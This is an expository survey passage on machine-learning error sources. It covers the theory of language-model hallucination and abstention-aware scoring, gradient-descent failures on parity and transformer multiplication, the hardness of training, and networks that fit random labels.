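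Distribution shift is another possible explanation for the errors of models used without further training, since their developers did not train them on lists of invented people's tastes. Weller and colleagues argued against this explanation because training on similar queries helped so little. That result shows that 2,000 examples did not close the gap for a single-vector model. It does not rule out that the original model failed because of distribution shift and the retrained one because of estimation error.

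Approximation error may matter more for queries with larger or more complicated sets of answers. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that some ranking tasks require exponentially more from single-vector models than from models with several vectors per text. They built a test called ANDOR from these tasks and found that further training barely helped single-vector models but substantially improved multi-vector ones. The proof is stronger evidence of a representational limit than the training result, because single-vector models also fail to benefit from training on LIMIT, where nearly all of the shortfall has other causes.

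## Rare facts in language models

A person's name does not determine their birthday, so a model cannot work out the date if it is missing from the training data, however large the network or long the training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

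Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues proved that language models can be expected to make false statements even if every sentence in their training text is true, so errors in that text cannot be the only explanation.

### Next-word prediction and calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing text, a stage called pretraining. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training minimises the logarithmic loss. Multiplying the probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, so the model also defines a distribution over statements. Sampling from that distribution generates text.

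The Bayes optimum for this objective is the true distribution of text. If that text contains only true statements, a model with zero excess risk never generates a false one. False statements must then come from approximation, estimation or optimisation error.

The theorems below use the concept of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast. This is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day meets it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) adapts the idea to generated statements by grouping together all statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group has the same total probability under the model as in real text. Its miscalibration is the amount of probability that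 would have to move between groups to make the totals match.

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Suppose a group of statements makes up 15 per cent of real text but only 10 per cent of what a model generates. Multiplying the group's probabilities by a factor slightly above 1, and reducing the others to compensate, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues showed that the mismatch equals the slope of the loss with respect to this factor. If the model class allows this adjustment, both the slope and the mismatch are zero at a minimum of the loss. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after later training with rewards.

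This argument concerns the population risk. A model that minimises the empirical risk by memorising its training text is calibrated to that text but not necessarily to new text.

### Estimating the probability of unseen facts

Suppose a body of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. Alan Turing devised an estimator, published by I. J. Good in 1953, for the probability that the next mention will concern someone whose birthday is not in the text. The estimate is the share of mentions that occur exactly once, which here is 200/1,000, or 20 per cent.

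To see why, if we set aside one of the 1,000 mentions at random, the chance that the other 999 do not contain that person's birthday is exactly 200/1,000. If all mentions are independent draws from one distribution, comparing a new mention with the 1,000 old ones is almost the same as comparing the one set aside with the other 999, so we can use the same fraction to estimate the chance that the new mention gives a birthday not found in the old ones.

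To see why, let person i account for a share pᵢ of all mentions. The probability that the next mention concerns person i and none of the n earlier ones did is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The sum of this over all people is the expected missing mass, the statistical term for the total probability of unseen birthdays. The expected share of the n mentions that concern someone mentioned only once is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The two sums differ by at most 1/n, whatever the values of pᵢ, so we can make the estimate without knowing how many people there are or how famous each one is.

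An estimate from a single sample can still be inaccurate. The guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use says that, with 95 per cent confidence, the estimate is within 16 percentage points of the missing mass for a sample of 1,000 mentions, and within about half a percentage point for a million.

More training text does not necessarily eliminate the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections, the share of items that occur exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from their training text, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once.

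### The theorem of Kalai and Vempala

Kalai and Vempala studied arbitrary pieces of information, such as who ate what for lunch, where and when. They assumed that each training document contains at most one such piece, that all of them are true, and that the model generates text without a prompt. With at least 99 per cent probability, whatever the training algorithm,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 6.2/√n,

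where n is the number of training documents. The argument has three steps:

1. By the Good-Turing estimate, if 20 per cent of the facts in the training data occur once, unseen facts make up about 20 per cent of real text.
2. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about the same 20 per cent, because otherwise the statements it has seen would receive more than their share.
3. The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of the 20 per cent goes to false ones.

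The last correction term accounts for sampling error in the first step, the miscalibration term accounts for failures of the second step, and the ratio mainly accounts for guesses that happen to be true.

The third step needs a further assumption, which Kalai and Vempala call regularity. Given the training data, all unseen statements must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability in real text. This excludes facts that follow a pattern. For example, if someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly state a lunch it has never read about. A relaxed version of the theorem allows some unevenness in these probabilities but has a larger ratio term.

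The theorem gives a weak bound for birthdays because each person has only one true birthday and 364 false ones. At 99 per cent confidence, the ratio term is at least 300/364, or 0.82. This exceeds the 20 per cent of facts seen once, so the bound is uninformative. At 90 per cent confidence, the term falls to about 0.08. The theorem works better for lunches, since false combinations of person, food, place and time vastly outnumber true ones.

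In general, this lower bound on the rate of false statements cannot be raised much. Kalai and Vempala constructed a nearly calibrated model that picks a random fact from its training data 80 per cent of the time and a random unseen statement otherwise. Its rate of false statements is at most the share of facts seen once.

*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) shows that giving up calibration is not enough for a developer to avoid false statements. The paper defines innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If at most K statements are true, and no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another, the probability that a new statement is true is at most K divided by the number of unseen statements. So if a model makes new statements 5 per cent of the time, nearly all of them will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. The paper's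 bounds also do not weaken as the training text grows, unlike the version of Kalai and Vempala's bound that assumes only that unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

Das and Srivastava's result still relies on that assumption, so it applies to facts without a pattern. A model that has learned arithmetic can correctly state a sum that nobody has written down.

### From generating statements to judging them

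Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". They compared generating statements with an easier task, Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels individual statements as valid or invalid. Half of the test statements come from real text, and half are picked at random from the plausible false statements.

Any language model can serve as such a classifier. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then

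rate of false statements ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ,

where δ is the difference between the model's total probability for the accepted statements and their total probability in real text. It is a mild form of miscalibration. The proof considers the two kinds of misclassification separately:

1. The model generates each wrongly accepted false statement with a probability above 1/E, but the statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. Such statements therefore add at least twice as much to the rate of false statements as to the misclassification rate.
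2. The classifier also rejects some valid statements. Because real text supplies half of the test, twice their contribution to the misclassification rate equals their probability in real text.
3. The model gives the rejected statements, valid and false together, that same probability to within δ. The valid ones can take up at most V/E of it, since each has a probability of at most 1/E, and the rest goes to false statements.

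The second step uses the assumption that real text contains no false statements.

Suppose a person's birthday does not appear in the model's training data, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Then V = 1 and E = 364. Every date falls below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, which is correct for the false dates and wrong for the true one. The misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ = 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364 = 0.99725, and the model's actual rate of false statements is 364/365 = 0.99726.

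To apply the inequality to many facts at once, Kalai and colleagues assumed that the answer to each question is an independent random choice. Training cannot depend on answers missing from the data, so the proof can treat them as chosen after training has ended. On those questions the classifier does no better than chance on average. Combining this with the Good-Turing estimate gives, with at least 99 per cent probability,

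rate of false statements ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share that are the only example answering their question, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays m is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point, compared with 82 points in the earlier theorem. If s is 20 per cent and the model is calibrated, the bound depends on N as follows.

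| Training examples | Allowance for sampling error (percentage points) | Minimum rate of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 242 | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 18.9% |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, we should expect at least 20 per cent false birthdays. That is a good approximation for a very large dataset and a calibrated model, but the theorem guarantees nothing for the 1,000 birthdays in the earlier example. It also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Users who ask about more obscure people can expect more false answers.

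The inequality also covers approximation error. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If it must complete each one with "her mind" or "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

### Why a lower risk can bring more false statements

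A model that repeats random sentences from its training text never makes a false statement if all of that text is true. In an unrestricted model class, it is also the empirical risk minimiser, because matching the training text's frequencies minimises the average logarithmic loss. But it assigns zero probability to every unseen true statement, so its population risk is infinite. In the birthday example, its δ is about 0.2 because it assigns all its probability to statements that make up only 80 per cent of real text.

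A model that spreads 20 per cent of its probability over the possible birthdays of unseen people has a finite population risk. When such a birthday appears in new text, the model's loss on the date is log 365, or about 5.9, whereas the Bayes optimum's loss would be 0. The guessing model predicts better than the copying model, although only the guessing model makes false statements. As with early stopping, its population risk is lower because it does not minimise the empirical risk.

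Both models therefore fall short because their data are finite, but only the one that guesses makes false statements as a result. If the developer wants true statements rather than good predictions, part of the problem is that the objective is misspecified, because the logarithmic loss favours "I don't know" only as often as that reply occurs in the text.

A model can have a low loss and still rarely make false statements. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the word "yay" 99 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. Its rate of false statements is below 1 per cent, and its loss rises by at most log 100, or about 4.6 per document, which is small relative to the total loss on a long document. The model is useless, but it shows why the theorems have to assume calibration as well as good prediction.

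### Abstention, repeated facts and later training

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements. The theorem accounts for this through δ. If 5 per cent of the answers in the training text are "I don't know", this model has a δ of 0.95, which makes the bound vacuous.

The bound is also uninformative for facts that the training text repeats. Language models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, but they have often invented books and articles, although most publications appear in several places. In 2023 a US court fined lawyers $5,000 after they submitted invented cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest that such errors may come from limited model capacity, which would make them approximation errors. In that case a database of titles would help even if it contained nothing beyond the training text.

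Both theorems concern pretrained models. Developers then train their models further, for instance on human ratings of answers, which can reduce false statements but leave the models less well calibrated. Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable.

Some researchers, including Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), argue that hallucination cannot be avoided. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system with a database of questions and a calculator could answer the questions these cover and say "I don't know" to the rest. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. The reply is correct, but it shows only that a system with narrow coverage can avoid false statements. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite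 proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after further training, even when they can abstain, because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but an abstention may score lower on its scale than a fair answer that contains false statements.

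"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining to answer scores zero. A model that is right with probability c then expects c − (1 − c)L points from answering, which is positive only if c exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Teachers have long used such penalties in exams, but stating the penalty to the model and adding it to the main benchmarks is new. The proposal targets the main benchmarks because comparisons between models give little weight to separate hallucination tests.

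Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in the peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Four models from 2025 answered the questions with and without a consistency check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The published scores imply the following percentages, to within about one point.

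| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

For GPT-5, the check reduced wrong answers by 30 points and correct answers by 7. The model could therefore have avoided most of its wrong answers by using information it could already produce. Yet a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank every model lower with the check than without it. When the questions included the scoring rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero, where the models chose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

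This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalise one useful remedy. It is weaker evidence that such scores are why models guess, because the experiment did not examine how developers choose what to release. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions, although its developer, Anthropic, faces the same benchmarks as other developers.

Stating the penalty also did not make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model that abstains well when a test states the penalty may still guess in ordinary use.

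### Newer models and search tools

Figures for models released in 2026 are less reliable. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. It also lists an accuracy of 57 per cent for GPT-5.5. That accuracy and the model's hallucination rate add up to more than 100 per cent, so the hallucination rate cannot be a share of all questions. It may be a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The rates are therefore not comparable with those on SimpleQA, and they do not show how often each model abstained.

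A model with a search tool can look up a birthday that was not in its training data. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced false statements. The SimpleQA experiment did not compare models with and without search, so it does not show how much search helps current systems. Search cannot find a birthday that nobody has published, and a test that counts only correct answers still rewards guessing when search finds nothing.

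## Long multiplication and parity

Multiplication and parity both follow exact rules. Long multiplication gives the product of two numbers from their digits, and parity is whether a set of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. A short program can therefore generate as many correct training examples of either task as a developer wants. Small neural networks can perform both tasks, so approximation error is zero, and enough data makes estimation error negligible. If a trained network still fails, the cause is optimisation error, meaning the training algorithm did not find a solution that exists.

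A model class can represent a function if some setting of the weights computes it. An algorithm can learn the function if it finds such a setting from examples in reasonable time. Universal approximation theorems are only about representation.

### Parity over a hidden subset

In the hard version of parity, the learner sees strings of d bits and must report whether a hidden subset of positions contains an odd or even number of ones. There are 2^d possible subsets. If the hidden positions are 1, 3 and 4 out of five, the answer for 10110 is odd because it has three ones in those positions, and the answer for 10010 is even because it has two.

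A network with one hidden layer can compute any of these parities, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, showed by construction. Let s be the number of ones in the hidden positions, and let ReLU(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For an even number m, three neurons compute

ReLU(s − m + ½) − 2 ReLU(s − m) + ReLU(s − m − ½).

This is ½ when s = m and 0 when s is any other whole number. Adding up one such triple for each even m from 0 to d gives ½ when s is even and 0 when s is odd. For 30 bits, this takes 48 hidden neurons.

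The task also needs very little data. Each example gives one linear equation about which positions belong to the subset, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For 30 bits, 40 random examples identify the subset with probability above 99.9 per cent, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead trained networks by gradient descent, with ten hidden neurons per input bit. Accuracy after a given number of training steps fell as the number of bits grew. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than random guessing after a reasonable training time, although they had six times as many neurons as the construction needs. Guessing is wrong half the time, so optimisation error accounts for the entire 50-percentage-point shortfall.

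### How much the gradient depends on the subset

Gradient descent can find the subset only if the gradient differs from one subset to another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured this difference with a variance. They fixed the network's weights, considered the gradient of the population risk for every possible target function, and took the average squared distance of these gradients from their mean. For parities, they proved that

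variance of the gradient ≤ G² / 2^d,

where G² is an upper limit on the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. For squared loss, the proof has three steps:

1. The gradient of the risk is the average of (output − correct answer) × g, where g is the gradient of the output. The output and g are the same for every subset, so the subset matters only through the average of correct answer × g, which measures how strongly the two are correlated.
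2. Write even as +1 and odd as −1. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average of their product is zero. Functions with this property are orthogonal.
3. The squared correlations of any function with a family of orthogonal functions of size 1 add up to at most the function's average square. The total over all 2^d parities is therefore at most G², and the average is at most G²/2^d.

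The following table gives the bound for G = 1.

| Bits | Possible subsets | Bound on the variance | Square root of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00098 | 0.031 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00003 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The gradient can still differ clearly between subsets with three bits, but with 30 bits it is nearly the same for almost all of them. The algorithm estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, with a sampling variance of up to about G²/B. Averaging out this noise could take a batch of around 2^d examples, which is more than a billion for 30 bits. At 100 bits, the differences are also far smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for numbers near 1.

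The bound applies to every architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not remove the problem. The difficulty depends on the number of candidate subsets. If the developer knows that the subset consists of all the bits, there is only one candidate, and suitable networks can learn the task. For a subset of known size k among n bits, *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) cites a lower bound of the order of n^k on the number of samples needed. For 100 bits, that is about a million samples for k = 3 and 10²⁰ for k = 10.

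The variance bound does not prove that gradient training must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual inputs, because those gradients depend on the individual answers. Averaging the gradients removes most of that information. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) conjectures that gradient descent could learn parity quickly from carefully designed starting weights. The evidence is therefore strong for networks trained in the usual way, but it does not cover every procedure that uses gradients.

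The failure can also occur without local minima, which are points where every small change to the weights raises the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studied a network made of small multiplication tables arranged in a tree. For parity, its theorem rules out bad local minima of the kind it considers, and a path of falling loss always exists from a half-learned state. But any such path has an order of at least n/2 for n bits, and gradient descent uses only first-order information.

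### Training a transformer to multiply

Ordinary training can also fail on multiplication, even though the task has no hidden subset and schoolchildren learn a method for it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers. Their main model had two layers with four attention heads each. An attention head brings information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. They trained the model from scratch on 80,800 problems and tested it on 1,000 others.

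Ordinary training gave the model only the two numbers and their product. The model got about 1 per cent of products right, although 81 per cent of individual digits were correct. These figures did not improve between 13 and 60 passes through the data. A larger model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

Bai and colleagues then trained the same two-layer architecture with implicit chain of thought, a method in which the training examples at first include the written working. For 12 × 34, the working would be 48 + 360 = 408. After each pass through the data, they deleted another eight symbols from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. The resulting model got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any steps.

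The ordinary model also got only about 1 per cent of its training problems right, so it had not memorised them. The successful model has the same architecture and ends up with the same input format, so approximation error is close to zero. If we take the successful model as the empirical risk minimiser, nearly all of the 99-point shortfall is optimisation error. Unlike the optimisation error from early stopping, this error greatly increases the population risk.

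Bai and colleagues conclude that larger models do not solve the problem, but they also cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning. That is short of exact multiplication but far above 1 per cent, so their 12-layer test does not settle how much size helps.

Shu (2026), in *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems*, defines reachability error as the gap between the best model in the class and the best one that the training procedure could find within its budget. The remaining optimisation error is the gap between that reachable model and the one returned. Shu's equation has no term for estimation error, and the experiments search through 101 candidates without training any neural networks. The definition also counts a model as reachable if the procedure has any nonzero chance of finding it. Random starting weights might lie near a solution, so the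 reachability error could be almost zero even for a task that no real training run would learn. Shu also gives a version that requires a minimum probability, but the size of the error then depends on the minimum chosen. The distinction is useful, but it subdivides optimisation error and does not add a new source of excess risk.

### What the successful network computes

Long multiplication finds the product one digit at a time, with digit positions counted from the right, starting at 0. Digit k comes from multiplying each pair of digits, one from each number, whose positions sum to k, then adding these products and the carry from digit k − 1. The last digit of the total is digit k of the product, and the rest is the next carry. The calculation for 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965 is as follows.

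| Digit of the product | Sum of digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Answer digit | Does ordinary training learn this position? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 + 15 | 0 | 16 | 6 | yes |
| 2 | 0 + 3 + 15 | 1 | 19 | 9 | yes, but later |
| 3 | 5 + 0 + 3 + 40 | 1 | 49 | 9 | no |
| 4 | 15 + 0 + 8 | 4 | 27 | 7 | no |
| 5 | 15 + 0 | 2 | 17 | 7 | no |
| 6 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | no |
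| 7 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | yes |

The middle digits need the most information. Digit 1 depends on three digit products, including the one that produces its carry, while digit 3 depends on ten. Digit 7 depends on all the digit products, but the leading digits of the two numbers usually give a good estimate of it.

Bai and colleagues found that the successful network handles this in two stages. In the first layer, each attention head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about their product at the current position. In the second layer, the heads retrieve the stored products needed for the next answer digit. For digit 2, for example, they read from positions that hold the products of digits 0 and 2, 1 and 1, and 2 and 0, along with those needed for the carry. The network also represents the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon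 and the odd digits on the other.

Two tests showed that the ordinary network lacks this structure. Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and found that the network's middle output digits did not respond to all the input digits that determine their correct values. They also used a linear formula to predict the running sum from each network's internal state, and the predictions were much more accurate for the successful network.

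They then added a training signal based on this finding. At each answer digit, the network also had to predict the running sum through a linear formula applied to two of its attention heads, with a squared-error penalty. The two-layer model then reached 99 per cent accuracy without being trained on written working. As with the directly optimised search vectors, changing the loss led to a solution that training on the original loss had not reached.

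Bai and colleagues describe the ordinary network as stuck in a local optimum. They observed that the loss on the middle digits stops falling although nearly all of the remaining gradient comes from those digits. The same thing would happen if the gradient contained too little information about the right solution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point about an earlier image experiment by Gülçehre and Bengio, who had attributed a similar failure to local minima. The multiplication experiments show what the ordinary network failed to learn, but they do not establish why gradient descent failed to find it.

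### The layout of the problem

Many researchers blame long-range dependency for the difficulty of multiplication, because a digit of the product can depend on input digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that this dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line and having the network process them in a fixed number of layers.

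Wei placed the products of all pairs of binary digits on a two-dimensional grid. At each step, the products move diagonally towards the first column. Each cell in that column keeps the remainder after dividing its value by 2 and passes half of the value, rounded down, to the next cell. Every cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Wei tested only 50 random pairs at each length above 16 bits, too few to rule out an error rate of a few per cent.

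This result shows how much the layout matters once someone has supplied the steps. The grid already contains all the products of bits, and the training data gave the correct next state for each step, so Wei did not test whether a network could learn the method from answers alone. A transformer trained on the same grid also predicted single steps perfectly but failed when it had to repeat them on larger grids. Low training error therefore did not guarantee correct products, because it was measured on single steps of a task that required many.

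Besides written working and a new layout, a careful combination of training techniques can also help. Wei reports that Qiu, Li and colleagues used one to raise the accuracy of transformers on five-digit multiplication from 0 to 99.9 per cent. Wei's examples of such techniques include reversing the order of the output digits, making the network deeper, and moving from short problems to long ones. The combination worked only for numbers of a fixed length.

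### Why worst-case hardness is a poor guide

In the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that perfect training can be hard even for a tiny network. Their network has two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs one of two values, depending on whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Deciding whether any weights and thresholds classify every training example correctly is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves all instances of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

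The proof converts another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training problem. Set splitting asks whether we can divide some items into two parts so that no group on a given list lies entirely in one part. For items 1, 2 and 3 and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, we can put item 2 in one part and the others in the second. The conversion works as follows:

1. The input with only zeros is a positive example.
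2. For each item, the input with a single one in that item's position is a negative example. Here these are 100, 010 and 001.
3. For each group, the input with ones in the positions of all its items is a positive example. Here these are 110 and 011.

Each hidden node divides the inputs with a plane. Suppose the output node accepts an input only if both hidden nodes do. Each negative example must then be cut off by at least one plane, which sorts the items into two parts. If one plane cut off all the items of a group, it would also cut off the group's own example, which is positive. A perfect network therefore exists exactly when the items can be split. Six more examples rule out other ways of combining the hidden nodes.

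Later work extended the result to networks with ReLU neurons. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) lists these proofs, including one for a fixed number of inputs, and adds a proof that finding the smallest network for a task can also be hard.

Assuming that NP-complete problems have no efficient solution, these theorems show that every efficient algorithm fails on some training sets, but those may not include the ones developers use. The hard examples encode set-splitting puzzles. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), which proves an even stronger form of hardness, notes that its proof relies on an architecture chosen to be particularly difficult to train, and that practitioners may not need the exact optimum.

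A developer can also change the network. Blum and Rivest proved that, if inputs can take three values, training remains hard for a variant whose output node outputs 1 only when the outputs of the two hidden nodes differ. But a single node can classify any training set that this variant can, provided it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, and finding its weights takes polynomial time.

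Conversely, ordinary gradient training fails on parity even though, without noise, finding the hidden subset is computationally easy using a standard method for solving the equations. Predicting whether training will succeed requires knowing how the particular algorithm behaves on the particular task.

### Training on intermediate steps

Training on intermediate answers can turn one hard learning problem into several easy ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with groups of small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The network had to give the parity of the slopes in a group. When they trained it for 20,000 steps on the final answer alone, it learned the task for groups of one or two images but made no progress with three. When they also gave it the slope of each image, it learned the task for larger groups as well, in only 2,500 steps.

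*Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes how to break a hidden parity of k bits into a tree of two-bit parities, each with its own training signal. With 100 input bits, there are only 4,950 possible pairs, compared with about 10³⁰ possible subsets, so by the variance bound the gradient can contain far more information about the correct pair than about the correct subset. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can learn parity efficiently with such signals, but their model still has to write out the steps when it is used.

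*Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity with written steps, then give the answer directly after training gradually removes them. This resembles what Bai and colleagues observed for multiplication. However, the network has a built-in function that returns 0 for even whole numbers and 1 for odd ones, so training only has to find which bits determine the parity.

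The steps can follow different formats. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers learned parities from worked examples that processed the bits in different orders. The number of examples and the training time grew roughly in proportion to k.

Step-by-step training requires correct steps to train on. These are easy to supply for multiplication, but for a hidden parity they reveal the subset that the network is supposed to discover. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* reduces the need for supplied steps by letting the model form its own intermediate results. The model learns the parity of the first few bits, then includes one more bit at a time, reusing its previous result at each stage. This worked much better than training on the same sequence of problems without intermediate results, but the developer still has to provide answers to the shorter problems.

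Reinforcement learning also has this problem if it rewards only complete, correct solutions. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) studied a task in which each step is a small parity that builds on the previous one. A model that had to produce the whole chain of steps almost never succeeded by chance, so it almost never received a reward. If training supplies all but the last step, the model has much less to discover, and it can then learn to complete longer and longer parts of the chain.

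### Arithmetic in current language models

Large language models can do some multiplication without writing any steps. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve more than 90 per cent of three-digit problems this way, but five-digit problems are beyond even frontier models.

Models can multiply longer numbers by writing out their working, which divides the calculation into small steps, but each step still has to be correct. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes earlier evidence that accuracy falls quickly as numbers get longer and carries accumulate. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit multiplications. If a model gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it gets all 400 right only 67 per cent of the time.

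A calculator or a short program avoids these errors if the model calls it and copies the numbers correctly. Bai and colleagues note that some recent commercial models may use tools to multiply long numbers correctly. A correct product from such a model therefore does not show that its network has learned to multiply.

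## Networks that can fit random labels

Ordinary training on multiplication failed even on the training problems, but image classifiers often finish training with every training image labelled correctly. The network's empirical risk, measured as the share of wrong labels, is then zero, so we can take the network as the empirical risk minimiser and set its optimisation error to zero. An experiment from 2016 showed that its performance on new images can still be anything from good to useless.

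### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. Nothing in a picture predicts a random label, so a network can fit these labels only by memorising them.

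They tested small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They also tested multilayer perceptrons, whose first layer connects every pixel to every neuron. The table gives results without regularisation (measures that discourage a model from memorising its training data).

| Network | Parameters | True labels, training accuracy (%) | True labels, test accuracy (%) | Random labels, training accuracy (%) | Random labels, test accuracy (%) |
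|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on new images than guessing among the ten classes, which is right 10 per cent of the time. Yet training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. Inception also reached zero training error when the researchers replaced the images with random pixels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2 per cent of the random labels. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), most if not all architectures with more parameters than examples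 behave similarly.

Training accuracy is a poor predictor of test accuracy even when the labels are true. Inception and the three-layer perceptron have about the same number of parameters and both fit every training image, but their test accuracies differ by 33 percentage points.

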